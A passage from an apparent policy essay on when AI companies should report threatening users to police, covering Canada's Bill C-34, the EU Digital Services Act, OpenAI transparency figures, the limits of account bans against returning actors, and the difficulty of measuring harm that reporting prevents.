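With that chance, reporting a person who is going to kill eight people would save 1.2 lives on average, which easily justifies a phone call. But the company doesn't know which person that is. Suppose it has to make 1,000 reports to include one such killer. If one police visit in 1,000 ended in a death, the visits would kill about as many people as they saved, and the police would also have visited hundreds of harmless people. If the visits were calm conversations with a trained officer, many people would accept them. So the right threshold for reporting depends a good deal on how the police respond.

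A company can also involve someone other than the police. OpenAI has been testing a feature that alerts a contact the user trusts during a mental health crisis. The OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) notes that false alerts could cause distress and violate privacy. Such a feature would need more care for threats against others, because the trusted contact may be a relative, and the first victims in Tumbler Ridge were the attacker's relatives.

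### Rules, duties and missing numbers

OpenAI still reserves police reports for risks that are "imminent and credible", and mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI would now report the June 2025 account, it must be reading "imminent" loosely, or treating a risk as imminent before it knows the date. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report, which is mostly about hackers, propagandists and weapons developers, that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". That phrase sets no threshold to compare with OpenAI's.

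Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. Under the text published by Parliament, a chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. This wouldn't require the company to tell anyone else. The company would have to disclose its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", so it could apparently comply by disclosing that it has none.

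DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this part of the bill as a duty to publish policies and statistics rather than a duty to act. A new regulator could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. By 5 December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, DLA Piper expects that the whole bill may take years to come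 into force.

US law requires companies to report apparent child exploitation to a national clearinghouse, which, according to OpenAI, reviews the reports before sending them to the police. Federal law imposes no comparable general duty to report threats to life. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could in effect create one if the courts find that OpenAI should have alerted the police. A clearinghouse for threats might let companies report at a lower threshold, since its trained staff could dismiss weak reports before police visited anyone.

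The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* under this law covers ChatGPT Search, which is only part of what people use ChatGPT for.

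OpenAI reports that it received ten emergency requests from governments for user data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Its transparency page lists 28 such requests for the first half of 2026. The page has no count of how often OpenAI itself alerted the police to a threat to life, and no information on what the police found when it did.

Bill C-34 would fill part of this gap. Companies would have to tell the regulator how many times they notified the police, which agencies they notified and in what circumstances. As drafted, the bill doesn't mention outcomes, so a company could report 500 notifications without anyone learning how many concerned a real danger. It also doesn't require companies to count the cases that staff considered reporting but didn't, so the June 2025 decision would not have appeared in the figures.

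### What a ban achieves

A ban works best when the actor needs the model. Someone who runs a network of fake news sites and loses access has to find another way to produce articles. Someone who plans to shoot people does not need a chatbot, and the attack in Tumbler Ridge did not depend on the tool that the ban took away. Even when the model is essential, a ban can come too late. The Malian surveillance platform kept running after its developer lost access to Claude.

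Banned actors who want to return often can. The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned, the Bangladeshi fake-news operator went through 29 accounts, and a reseller serving biologists was back within days. These cases can't show how often banned actors return, because a persistent actor is more likely to appear in a threat report than one who gave up after the first ban.

A company's own records would probably also understate the return rate. Suppose it bans 100 actors, 40 return, and it recognises ten. Its records show a return rate of 10 per cent, because the 30 actors who came back unnoticed look the same as the 60 who stayed away. Bans therefore appear more effective when returning actors hide well. OpenAI, for example, had no sign until February 2026 that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had come back.

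Repeated bans can still prevent a lot of harm if the company recognises the actor quickly each time. The extortionist whom Anthropic banned in 2025 had reached a new victim roughly every two days. If he or she needed a week to resume after each ban, and Anthropic caught each new account after three days, the extortionist would be active for only three days in every ten. The number of victims would fall from about 15 in 30 days to four or five. A behavioural signature is therefore useful even if the company can't use it to find new actors, because it helps the company ban a known actor's new accounts sooner.

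This calculation assumes that the criminal can't work without Claude. If the criminal switched to another company's model for the seven days in between, the number of victims might hardly change, and Anthropic's records would look just as good.

### Harm that never happened

If OpenAI had called the RCMP in June 2025, and an officer had visited the user and arranged help that worked, the shooting would not have happened, but there would be no evidence that the call had prevented it. The records would show a report about a teenager who then committed no crime, so the call would be indistinguishable from a false alarm.

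Companies have the same difficulty with other kinds of misuse. Google had the criminals' attack code when it warned the flawed administration tool's developers, but it could say only that it may have prevented the break-ins. Even without the warning, the criminals might have quarrelled or lost interest.

To estimate the effect of reporting, researchers could in principle compare people whom a company reported with similar people whom it did not. The fairest comparison would be between cases just above and just below the reporting threshold, because they differ least in other ways. But mass violence is too rare for this method to measure the effect on deaths. If one flagged user in 10,000 went on to attack someone and reporting halved that risk, a reliable comparison would need nearly half a million people in each group.

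Less dramatic outcomes are common enough to measure. The police could tell the company whether they found a weapon, a written plan, a person who needed treatment, or someone who had been writing fiction. With a few hundred answers, the company could see how often its reports concerned a real danger, and whether lowering the threshold for reporting added mostly real cases or mostly false alarms.

Computer crime sometimes leaves more direct evidence. An organisation that cancels its stolen tokens after a warning can record later attempts to use them. Such an attempt would show that somebody still meant to get in and that cancelling the token had stopped that attempt. It would not show how much the intruder would have taken, or whether they later found another way in.
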